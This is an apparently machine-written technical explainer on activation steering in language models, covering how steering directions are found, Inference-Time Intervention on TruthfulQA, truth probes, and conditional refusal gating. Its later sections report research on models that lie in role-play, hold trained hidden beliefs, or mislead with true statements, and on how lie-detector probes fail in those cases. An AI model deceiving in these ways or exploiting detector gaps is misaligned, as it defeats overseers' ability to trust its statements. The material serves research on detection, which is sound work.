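# Steering and gating a language model's internal directions: how it works and what it guarantees about truth

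## Directions inside a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers first look for a pattern in those numbers that goes with some trait of the output, such as flattery, refusal or a fixation on weddings. They then push the numbers toward or away from that pattern. Steering needs no retraining and little data, and since 2023 it has become a common tool for studying and controlling models. Some researchers use it to try to get more truthful answers, but it is unclear whether this works, because steering changes the model's internal state, and whether a statement is true depends on the world.

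### From tokens to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats, so a 300-token answer takes 300 predictions.

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that suits steering well. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the list into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and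 the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Each layer computes something from the list of numbers it receives and adds the result to that list. The list is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the stream holds at one layer for one token. An activation has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering experiments, it has 1,600.

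Steering adds a term to the residual stream. Because the stream is a running sum, later layers receive the added term along with everything else, and it stays in the stream until some layer cancels it. But those layers respond to it in non-linear ways, and the short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture therefore guarantees nothing about what an added vector will do. Evidence that steering works has to come from experiments.

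The individual numbers in the stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the weights to match, would produce a model that behaves identically. So there is little reason to expect a single number, such as the 412th, to represent flattery. A better candidate is a direction, meaning a vector of length one that can have nonzero values in all the coordinates.

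### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than transformers. Researchers working with word vectors noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stated the general claim in the form that most later work cites, calling it the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each feature of the input has its own direction in activation space. If two features are present with intensities x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation contains the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The activation for a polite question in French would then include some amount of a politeness direction, a question direction and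 a French direction. Elhage and colleagues expected this because a neural network consists mostly of linear operations, for which directions are the natural format.

Chris Olah later clarified the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). His version requires that features combine by addition and that a more intense feature be a longer vector. The earlier wording had conflated this with the separate question of whether each feature occupies only one dimension.

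A model can apparently represent many more features than its activations have numbers, which the 2022 paper calls superposition. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. Steering along one direction is therefore liable to nudge neighbouring ones.

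In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples (models seem to lay out the days of the week in a circle), and the weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. They propose that any such claim should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. For example, researchers trained a small GPT on records of Othello games and tried to read the board from its activations with a linear classifier. The classifier was 62 to 75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% accurate at telling whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. The model did represent the board as directions, but they tracked whose stone was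 on each square rather than its colour.

Lee and colleagues also insist on a distinction relevant to steering, between features that can be read from the activations and features the model uses to produce its output. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, can show only that a feature is readable. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

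### Finding a direction

The commonest recipe starts from contrasting pairs of texts, alike except for the trait of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. Both members of a pair contain the same question with the same two options. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. The experimenters run both texts through the model, record the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer, subtract, and average over all the pairs:

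v = (1/n) × [(a₁⁺ − a₁⁻) + (a₂⁺ − a₂⁻) + … + (aₙ⁺ − aₙ⁻)]

Here n is the number of pairs, a⁺ is an activation from the side that shows the trait, and a⁻ is one from the other side. Averaging each side first and then subtracting gives the same result, which is why the method is called "difference of means".

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and there are two pairs of activations. The side with the trait has (5, 1) and (7, 3), with mean (6, 2). The other side has (1, 2) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is (4, 0), and dividing by its length, 4, gives the direction (1, 0). The second coordinate is 1 lower on the trait side in the first pair and 1 higher in the second, so these differences cancel in the average.

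Averaging removes accidents like that one, but not differences that appear in every pair. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer letter always separated by whether the letter was A or B, while separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. In one chat model with 7 billion parameters, the separation for refusal appeared abruptly at layer 10. If the flattering answer had always been A, their sycophancy vector would have been partly a vector for the letter A. Pairs of true and false sentences have the same problem if the true ones are also, say, more familiar.

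There are other routes to a direction:

- An experimenter can train a probe to tell the two sides apart and take its weights. As Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, explain, these form a vector perpendicular to the boundary the probe draws between the classes.
- Principal component analysis finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, and applied to the differences between paired activations it often picks out the trait.
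- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. One such entry in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model write about the bridge.
- Gradient descent can search for a vector directly, adjusting it step by step until adding it produces the wanted text.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses difference of means because it is simple and effective, but notes that the best method overall is still unclear.

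In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find vectors that made a frozen model reproduce particular sentences, but each vector required a new search. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed that subtraction could work similarly. Their method, Activation Addition, runs the model on a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's, and adds the difference to the activations of a new prompt. With the love vector added, the model completed "I hate you because" by praising the person's beauty. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

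Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extended this into a programme for reading and controlling concepts such as honesty, power-seeking and emotion, mostly using principal components. They also ranked four kinds of evidence that a direction represents a concept, from weakest to strongest: the direction correlates with the concept, pushing along it changes the output, removing it reduces performance, and restoring it brings the performance back.

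Contrastive Activation Addition followed two months later and replaced the single pair with hundreds to reduce noise. Its results were good but varied by behavior. In a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Researchers still usually compare new methods with these ones from 2023. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares its method with two of them. Its method replaces the fixed direction with an edit that a separate network computes from a written description.

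### Adding and removing

Almost everything done with a direction uses one measurement and two operations. The measurement is the projection, which is how far an activation extends along the direction. It is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), the projection is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3.

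Adding a multiple of the direction to an activation moves the activation a chosen distance along that direction. For example, adding 2 times the direction (1, 0) to the activation (3, 4) gives (5, 4), whose projection onto the direction is 5. In general, the operation is h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α moves the activation the opposite way.

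Removing the direction v from an activation h means subtracting the projection of h onto v, h·v, along that direction, which gives h − (h·v)v. Here the projection is 3, so the result is (0, 4).

The arithmetic is the same when the direction isn't parallel to an axis. Along (0.8, 0.6), which also has length one, the activation (3, 4) has projection 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. Adding 2 times the direction gives (4.6, 5.2). Removing the direction gives (−0.84, 1.12), which changes both coordinates and makes the projection zero.

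Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, however strong the trait was in it. Removal sets every projection to zero, so it changes activations with large projections more than those with small ones. Other controls use the same parts. For example, a control can leave the projection unchanged unless it passes a set limit.

### Layer, position and strength

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) counts 14 settings for a direction, from the wording of the pairs to the form of the intervention. Three of these settings matter most.

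The layer is usually near the middle of the network. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and got the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller Llama 2 model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40 so that half the network still comes after the intervention. That is a sensible reason, but researchers still lack a full explanation. The theoretical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, and Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why experiments keep finding the clearest directions in earlier layers.

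Steering involves choosing token positions both for reading activations and for changing them. To choose where to read, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* tried combinations and kept what worked, which was the last token of the prompt in three model families and the fifth from last in Qwen3, whose prompt format ends with an empty reasoning block. Activation Addition changes activations near the start of the prompt, while the contrastive method adds its vector at every token after the prompt.

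Strength is the setting most likely to ruin the result, because steering too weakly has no effect and steering too strongly turns the text into nonsense. Experimenters mostly choose a value by trying several and scoring the outputs, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes, and the values do not carry over from one set-up to another. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports gibberish beyond 0.4, whereas the Llama 2 experiments used 2 and −2. These numbers are not on the same scale, because the vectors differ in length and the personality study steered at all layers at once.

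Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens to next-token probabilities as the strength grows. In their simplified model, nothing stands between the steered activation and the unembedding. Each token's score therefore changes in a straight line as α rises, with a slope that depends on how well the token fits the direction. Softmax then makes the tokens compete. Suppose three candidates start with scores of 3, 2 and 0, and that each unit of strength adds 0, 1 and 2 to them:

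| Strength α | "awful" (slope 0) | "good" (slope 1) | "love" (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 4% | 26% | 71% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "good" rises at first because the word fits the direction, then falls because "love" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their model every token has a single peak like this, except those with the steepest slope, which only rise, and those with the lowest, which only fall. At high strength, a handful of tokens take all the probability, even if they don't fit the sentence. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, which leaves a useful range of strengths between too little and too much. The theory makes the unrealistic assumption that concepts are separate sets of tokens, but the researchers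 also checked its predictions on eleven language models. The peak also moves with the context, so one fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. This is one reason to use gates, which are rules that determine from the current activation whether or how strongly to steer.

In a real model, the layers above the point of intervention learned to handle the kind of activations that ordinary text produces. A strong push can move an activation outside that range, which Vogels and colleagues give as the reason that text collapses. Ordinary tests may not reveal the damage. Panickssery and colleagues found little change on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, at the strengths they used, but *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that declines in knowledge or fluency scores do not predict the loss of coherence. Coherence also broke down sooner when the experimenters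 amplified a trait than when they suppressed one.

### Truth, honesty and confidence

Researchers have extracted directions they call "truthfulness" and "honesty", which are easy to confuse. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting false statements, and honest if it asserts what it internally represents as true. A false answer can therefore have two causes. The model may represent the matter incorrectly and output what it represents, or it may represent the matter correctly and output something else.

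Suppose a model's training text named Sydney as the capital of Australia far more often than Canberra, and the model came to represent Sydney as the capital. If it answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital, its answer is honest but false. If an instruction to mislead the user made it answer "Canberra", the answer would be dishonest even though it is true.

Confidence is distinct from both truth and sincerity. It is the probability the model gives to an answer, or the certainty its wording conveys. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model might give Sydney a probability of 99% or 55%, and might write "certainly Sydney" or "Sydney, I think". Sydney is wrong in every case, because the capital is Canberra, and a hedged answer can be just as sincere as a flat one.

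Steering could act on any of the three. A push toward confidence might remove "I think" without correcting the mistake. A push toward honesty, if it worked perfectly, would make a model that believes the capital is Sydney answer "Sydney" even when told to mislead. A probe that read the model's beliefs without error would still mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. The model could honestly answer "Canberra" only if it came to represent Canberra as the capital, for example from a reliable document placed in the prompt.

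## Steering toward truthful answers on TruthfulQA

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Li, Patel and colleagues, described the first well-known attempt to steer a language model toward truth. They targeted mistakes where the model seems to represent the right answer internally but writes a wrong one. Their method, ITI for short, pushes the outputs of 48 small components of the network in fixed directions at every token. ITI raised the share of questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark that Alpaca, an instruction-following model, answered truthfully from 33% to 67%. Whether Alpaca became more truthful more generally depends on what the benchmark counts as truthful and on what those directions represent.

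### What the benchmark counts as truthful

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions on which popular belief is often wrong, in 38 categories such as health, law and superstition. The questions were written to elicit what the paper terms imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. For example, when the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. In most of the model families tested, the largest models were the least truthful, presumably because they had learned the training text best.

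The questions are deliberately hard. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would therefore score 100% for truthfulness, so TruthfulQA also grades whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best GPT-3 set-up gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%.

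People did the original grading, which is expensive, so Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model on the human verdicts. When this "GPT-judge" graded answers from models whose answers were not in its training data, its verdicts matched the human ones 90 to 96% of the time. Li and colleagues used graders of this kind, and their main measure was the truthfulness score multiplied by the informativeness score.

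### From probes to a push

The attention part of each transformer layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head produces a short vector, and the layer converts these vectors to the size of the residual stream and adds them to it. LLaMA-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

Li and colleagues first looked for heads whose output differed between true and false answers. They paired TruthfulQA's questions with its reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs labeled true or false. They ran every pair through the model and recorded each head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many of the probes did no better than guessing. The best, for the 18th head of the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time.

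They read this as a sign that the model contains knowledge that is missing from its answers, since the probe's accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because guessing between true and false is right half the time, while a model writing an answer from scratch doesn't start with even odds.

The next step was to rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the top K. For each of these, Li and colleagues needed a direction θ, and they compared two candidates: the probe's weights and the difference of means between true and false answers. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, which shows how much the outputs normally vary in that direction. While the model writes, ITI adds α × σ × θ to the output of each chosen head. The full update of the residual stream x at a layer is

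x_new = x + Σ Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h)

where a_h is the ordinary output of head h, Q_h converts it to the size of the stream, and θ_h is zero for heads outside the top K. If a head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 along its direction and α is 15, the push is 3 units long. Scaling by σ lets one value of α serve for all the heads, even though some produce larger numbers than others.

Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 after trying a range of values on 81 questions. The method applies the same push at every token and for every question, so it has no gate. The push amounts to one constant vector per layer, and they point out that one could write it into the model's weights.

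### The scores

Each cell gives the score without and with ITI. Vicuna, like Alpaca, is a version of LLaMA with further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

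For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues took the directions from only 5% of the questions, to allow a fair comparison with the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt. On the combined measure, prompting scored 49.5%, ITI scored 43.5%, and the two together scored 51.4%. For Alpaca and Vicuna, they took directions from one half of the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

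The choice of direction mattered. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, pushing along random directions raised the combined score from 30.5% to 31.2%, even at a strength of 20 standard deviations. Using the probe's weights as the direction raised it to 34.8%, and using the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. The difference of means therefore worked better than the probe's direction, even though the probe's direction best separates true from false answers. The random control also shows that the gain did not come from disturbing the model in general.

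The gains were smaller outside TruthfulQA. With the same directions and settings, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. In the first two tests, the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than one plausible false answer that GPT-4 wrote.

Results on later models are uneven. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, fitted an ITI vector to a multiple-choice test on hallucination and added it to the residual stream at a single layer. The rate of choosing the target answer rose from 58% to 88% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 72% to 78% for Gemma-7B, but stayed at 52% for Qwen2.5-7B. The test was not TruthfulQA, and the intervention was simpler than the original, but the results show that success on one model does not reliably predict success on another.

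### How much of the gain is caution

Since "I have no comment" counts as truthful, steering a model toward caution would raise its truthfulness score without making its answers more accurate. Li and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more of these replies, and that the combined score rose with steering strength and then fell. They also encouraged these replies by following the benchmark's standard practice of instructing the model to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

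Dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score roughly measures how informative the answers were. Steering lowers this ratio from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna and from 97% to 89% for LLaMA-7B. For Alpaca it falls only from 99% to 98%, so an increase in uninformative answers cannot explain why its truthfulness doubled.

But a model can be cautious and still give an answer that passes as informative. Many of the benchmark's true answers are denials, such as that nothing happens if you walk under a ladder, or that there is no food that all Chinese people enjoy. Steering along a direction that represented "deny the premise" would do well on such questions, and some of the steered answers fit this pattern. When asked whether most Korean women have had plastic surgery, the unsteered model correctly said no, while the steered one said there was no reliable data. LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice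 scores also suggest a habit of denial, because the gain almost vanished when the model had to rank ready-made answers rather than write new ones. The improvements on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are evidence against denial being the whole explanation, since those questions mostly have ordinary positive answers, though the TriviaQA gain was only 1.5 points.

Li and colleagues also took their directions from TruthfulQA itself. They tested each direction on questions they had not used to find it, but the same people had written both sets of questions and favoured popular myths in both. Lin and colleagues had intended the benchmark for models that had seen no examples from it, and suspected that scores obtained with examples would overstate how truthful a model is elsewhere. They also warned that a good score does not imply truthfulness in specialised fields, long articles or extended conversations.

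Grading adds some noise. Two outside researchers disagreed with 6 to 7% of the reference answers, and Li and colleagues found that the automatic grader slightly overestimated truthfulness. Their list of answers that went from false to true includes the statement that winters in London and New York are similar, although New York's are colder and snowier according to the reference answer. Errors like this are too few to account for a gain of 17 to 34 points, but they make smaller differences less certain.

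### The dispute over a truth direction

ITI assumes that some direction in the activations is related to truth. Researchers were already debating this when ITI appeared. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and these worked well even on topics left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and tested them on sentences containing "not". The probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on a set of scientific facts, but only 37 to 41% of the time on the negated versions, which is worse than chance. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised this to only 53 to 60%.

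They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to one, while discouraging it from settling on one half for both. The quantity to minimise is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

A probe that captured the model's beliefs with certainty would bring this loss to zero, but so would one that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it. In two of the three layers that Levinstein and Herrmann examined, the trained probes behaved roughly like the second kind. Accuracy was between 50 and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible under this method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency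 condition. In their experiments, unsupervised methods picked up the most prominent feature of the activations, whether or not it was related to knowledge.

According to Levinstein and Herrmann, labels avoid that problem but create another. To label sentences reliably, researchers have to choose undisputed ones. The true sentences among these are also commonly believed, easily verified and found in textbooks. A probe that picked up any of these properties would score as well as one that picked up truth, and better wherever a label repeats a common mistake.

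In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) replied with cleaner data and harder tests. They used short, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and tried to rule out the possibility that probes merely detect likely text. Negated sentences help separate truth from likelihood. For example, the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Among negated translations, the probability a model gave a sentence had a correlation of −0.89 with the sentence's truth. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on such data. But in the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations without negation. It is hard to see what those two datasets share apart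 from truth or something very close to it.

They also checked whether the model uses the direction. They gave it two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement to be marked, and added the direction to the activations at the end of the new statement. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model marks false statements TRUE as confidently as it marks true ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the difference of means from the city sentences and their negations scored 0.85. Subtracting it to make the model mark true statements FALSE scored 0.97. A direction from ordinary probe training on the same data scored only 0.33 when added and 0.52 when subtracted, which fits the finding from ITI that a direction can classify statements well but steer the model poorly.

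Marks and Tegmark could not explain why a direction taken from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements in the data, scored 0.70 and 0.54. They also conceded Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection, that a dataset of uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

Marks and Tegmark applied a push along a truth direction while the model processed a statement already in the prompt. When the push worked, the model accepted a wrong translation as right. Li and colleagues applied theirs while the model was generating its answers, and the answers improved. Neither method checked the statements against the world.

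### Why "not" broke the probes

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated sentences. They found that true and false statements differ along two directions. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true in every case. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones. In their model, the activation for a statement is approximately

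a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

Suppose that μ is zero, t_G is (2, 0) and t_P is (0, 3). The vectors are not scaled to length one because their lengths matter here. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the direction t_G + t_P, or (2, 3), because true and false affirmative sentences are furthest apart along it.

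| Sentence | Truth | Activation | Score along (2, 3) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−2, −3) | −13 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (2, −3) | −5 | 4 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−2, 3) | 5 | −4 |

If a positive score means "true", the affirmative probe misclassifies both negated sentences, while the general direction classifies all four sentences correctly. If the two parts were equally long, the negated sentences would score zero and the probe could only guess. Levinstein and Herrmann's below-chance results are what we would expect if the polarity-sensitive part is longer.

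Bürger and colleagues found this structure in LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. They classified 94% of statements on new topics correctly using the general direction, with a correction for sentence length and polarity. An ordinary probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences did equally well, so most of the improvement came from the training data. On sentences joined by "and" or "or", which neither method was trained on, accuracy dropped to 75% for their method and 70% for the ordinary probe.

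They then tested their detector on lies that the model produced itself. In one scenario, LLaMA3-8B played an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with termites, and a buyer asked about bugs. The detector separated lies from truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for the ordinary probe. The sample was small, with 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies that the first author sorted by hand from 208 responses.

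None of this settles whether the direction tracks truth or common belief, because the statements are still undisputed. In TruthfulQA, by contrast, the popular answer is usually false, so a direction learned from it cannot simply track popularity, but it could track caution or a habit of contradicting myths. If a single direction worked on both kinds of data, that would rule out more of these alternative explanations than success on either kind alone.

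### Truth probes since 2025

More recent work supports the existence of a truth signal but suggests that it is less dependable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way such a signal can arise. In their data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading predicts the rest better. Their one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts, then over a much longer period learned to separate true from false statements along a line. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. If large models acquire the signal this way, it partly reflects which statements appear together, and an error that is often repeated in otherwise accurate texts would probably fall on the true side of the line.

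The signal also appears in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small, newer model. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a single direction in that model ranked a true statement above a false one about 94% of the time. A probe using the whole activation reached 99%, so the single direction misses some of the available information.

Probes have done worse on harder tests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues including Bürger (2026), examines what happens when a model plays someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. The researchers ran eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted this kind of problem for unsupervised probes, which cannot distinguish the model's knowledge from that of a character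 it is simulating.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lying, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. On these models, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities performed much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, with 82% accuracy averaged over lies and honest answers. Cooney attributes part of the judge's success to the method used to verify the hidden beliefs, which favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning.

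Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, an estate agent who answers a question about termites with "the house had a full inspection last year" may mislead the buyer without saying anything false.

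Truth probes generalize fairly well to new topics, and to negated sentences if the training data includes some. They generalize much less well when the model adopts a persona or has been trained to deceive, which is when someone would most want to rely on them.

### Facts the model lacks

ITI computes its vectors from other questions and fixes them before a new question arrives. Even if they tracked truth perfectly, they would contain no information specific to the new question, such as which cities get more rain than London. Whatever the steered model writes about rainfall still has to come from its weights and the prompt. Steering changes only which possible answer is most probable.

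That can be enough when the right answer is a close runner-up. If a model gives a popular myth a probability of 50% and the truth 40%, a push away from myths may reverse the order. But if a model has no information about which of four towns held a fair in 1931, and gives each of them 25%, a push might raise one town to 90%. Over many questions like this, the favoured town would still be right about one time in four, so the model would be more confident but no more accurate. The push could instead raise the probability of "I have no comment". TruthfulQA would count that as an improvement, and a reader might agree, but the model still could not name the town.

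As a partial exception, a researcher who knows which town it was could use gradient descent to store the answer in a vector, as Subramani and colleagues did with whole sentences. But the fact would then come from the researcher, and the vector wouldn't help with the next question.

ITI failed to correct many wrong answers. LLaMA-7B answered ten of the 17 weather questions in TruthfulQA falsely both with and without steering. Steering often just replaced one error with another. For example, when asked where it never stops raining, the unsteered model named the rain forest and the steered model named the desert. It isn't clear that the model lacked the relevant facts in all ten cases, since several of the questions rest on a false premise.

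## Steering only when a condition is met

A constant push acts on every token of every prompt, so it can damage responses to prompts that have nothing to do with the trait. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) steered a language model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic language, and toward stock refusals. Given "Once upon a time", the unsteered model began a story about an old man with two sons. Under a constant push, the steered model continued with "I had to create an instance of the 'User' class", although the prompt didn't mention bananas.

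Pushing an activation that is already harmless does not make the output any more harmless, as Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues point out in *GAPS* (2026). It only moves the activation away from the values that later layers learned to handle. A gate limits this by letting the activation h decide how much of the push to apply:

h_new = h + g(h) α v

Here v is the direction, α is the overall strength and g(h) is the value of the gate, usually between 0 and 1. Constant steering means g(h) is always 1. With a gate, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues could double the strength of the steering against bananas, and the model still wrote a fairy tale, about an old man with many children.

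### A switch for refusal

Pushing a model along a direction can make it refuse requests, but a constant push toward refusal makes it refuse harmless ones too. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) applied a constant push to a small Qwen model and asked it for two countries that use the euro. The model replied that it couldn't provide the information. Their method, CAST, pushes only when the prompt is of a chosen kind. It uses a condition direction c to recognise those prompts and a separate behaviour direction v for the push.

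To find a condition direction for harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories. They paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a harmless instruction. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, subtracted the overall mean from these averages, and took the direction along which the results varied most.

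While the model runs, CAST compares the activation with its own projection onto c, using cosine similarity. This amounts to dividing the size of the projection by the length of the activation. The similarity is 1 if the activation lies exactly along c and 0 if it is at right angles to it. If the similarity passes a threshold θ, the gate is 1 and the model gets the full push. Otherwise the gate is 0 and nothing changes. (In practice they also apply a function that compresses large values in the projection before comparing.)

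Suppose c is (1, 0), v is (0, 1), the threshold is 0.5 and the strength is 3:

| Activation | Projection on c | Length | Similarity | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | on | (4, 6) |
| (5, 12) | 5 | 13 | 0.38 | off | (5, 12) |

The gate stays off for the activation (5, 12) because its component along the condition direction, though larger than that of (4, 3), is a smaller fraction of its length. Constant steering would have moved both activations by 3.

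Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layer, threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below the threshold, and kept the one with the best F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is high only if most of the prompts that trigger the gate are harmful and most of the harmful prompts trigger it. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best combination was layer 7 with the gate opening when similarity is below 0.048. Surprisingly, this means harmful prompts are less similar to the harmful direction, probably because the direction came from activations with the mean subtracted, while the test uses activations as they are.

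They then tested the gate on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that had played no part in building it. Each cell gives the refusal rate without and with CAST:

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

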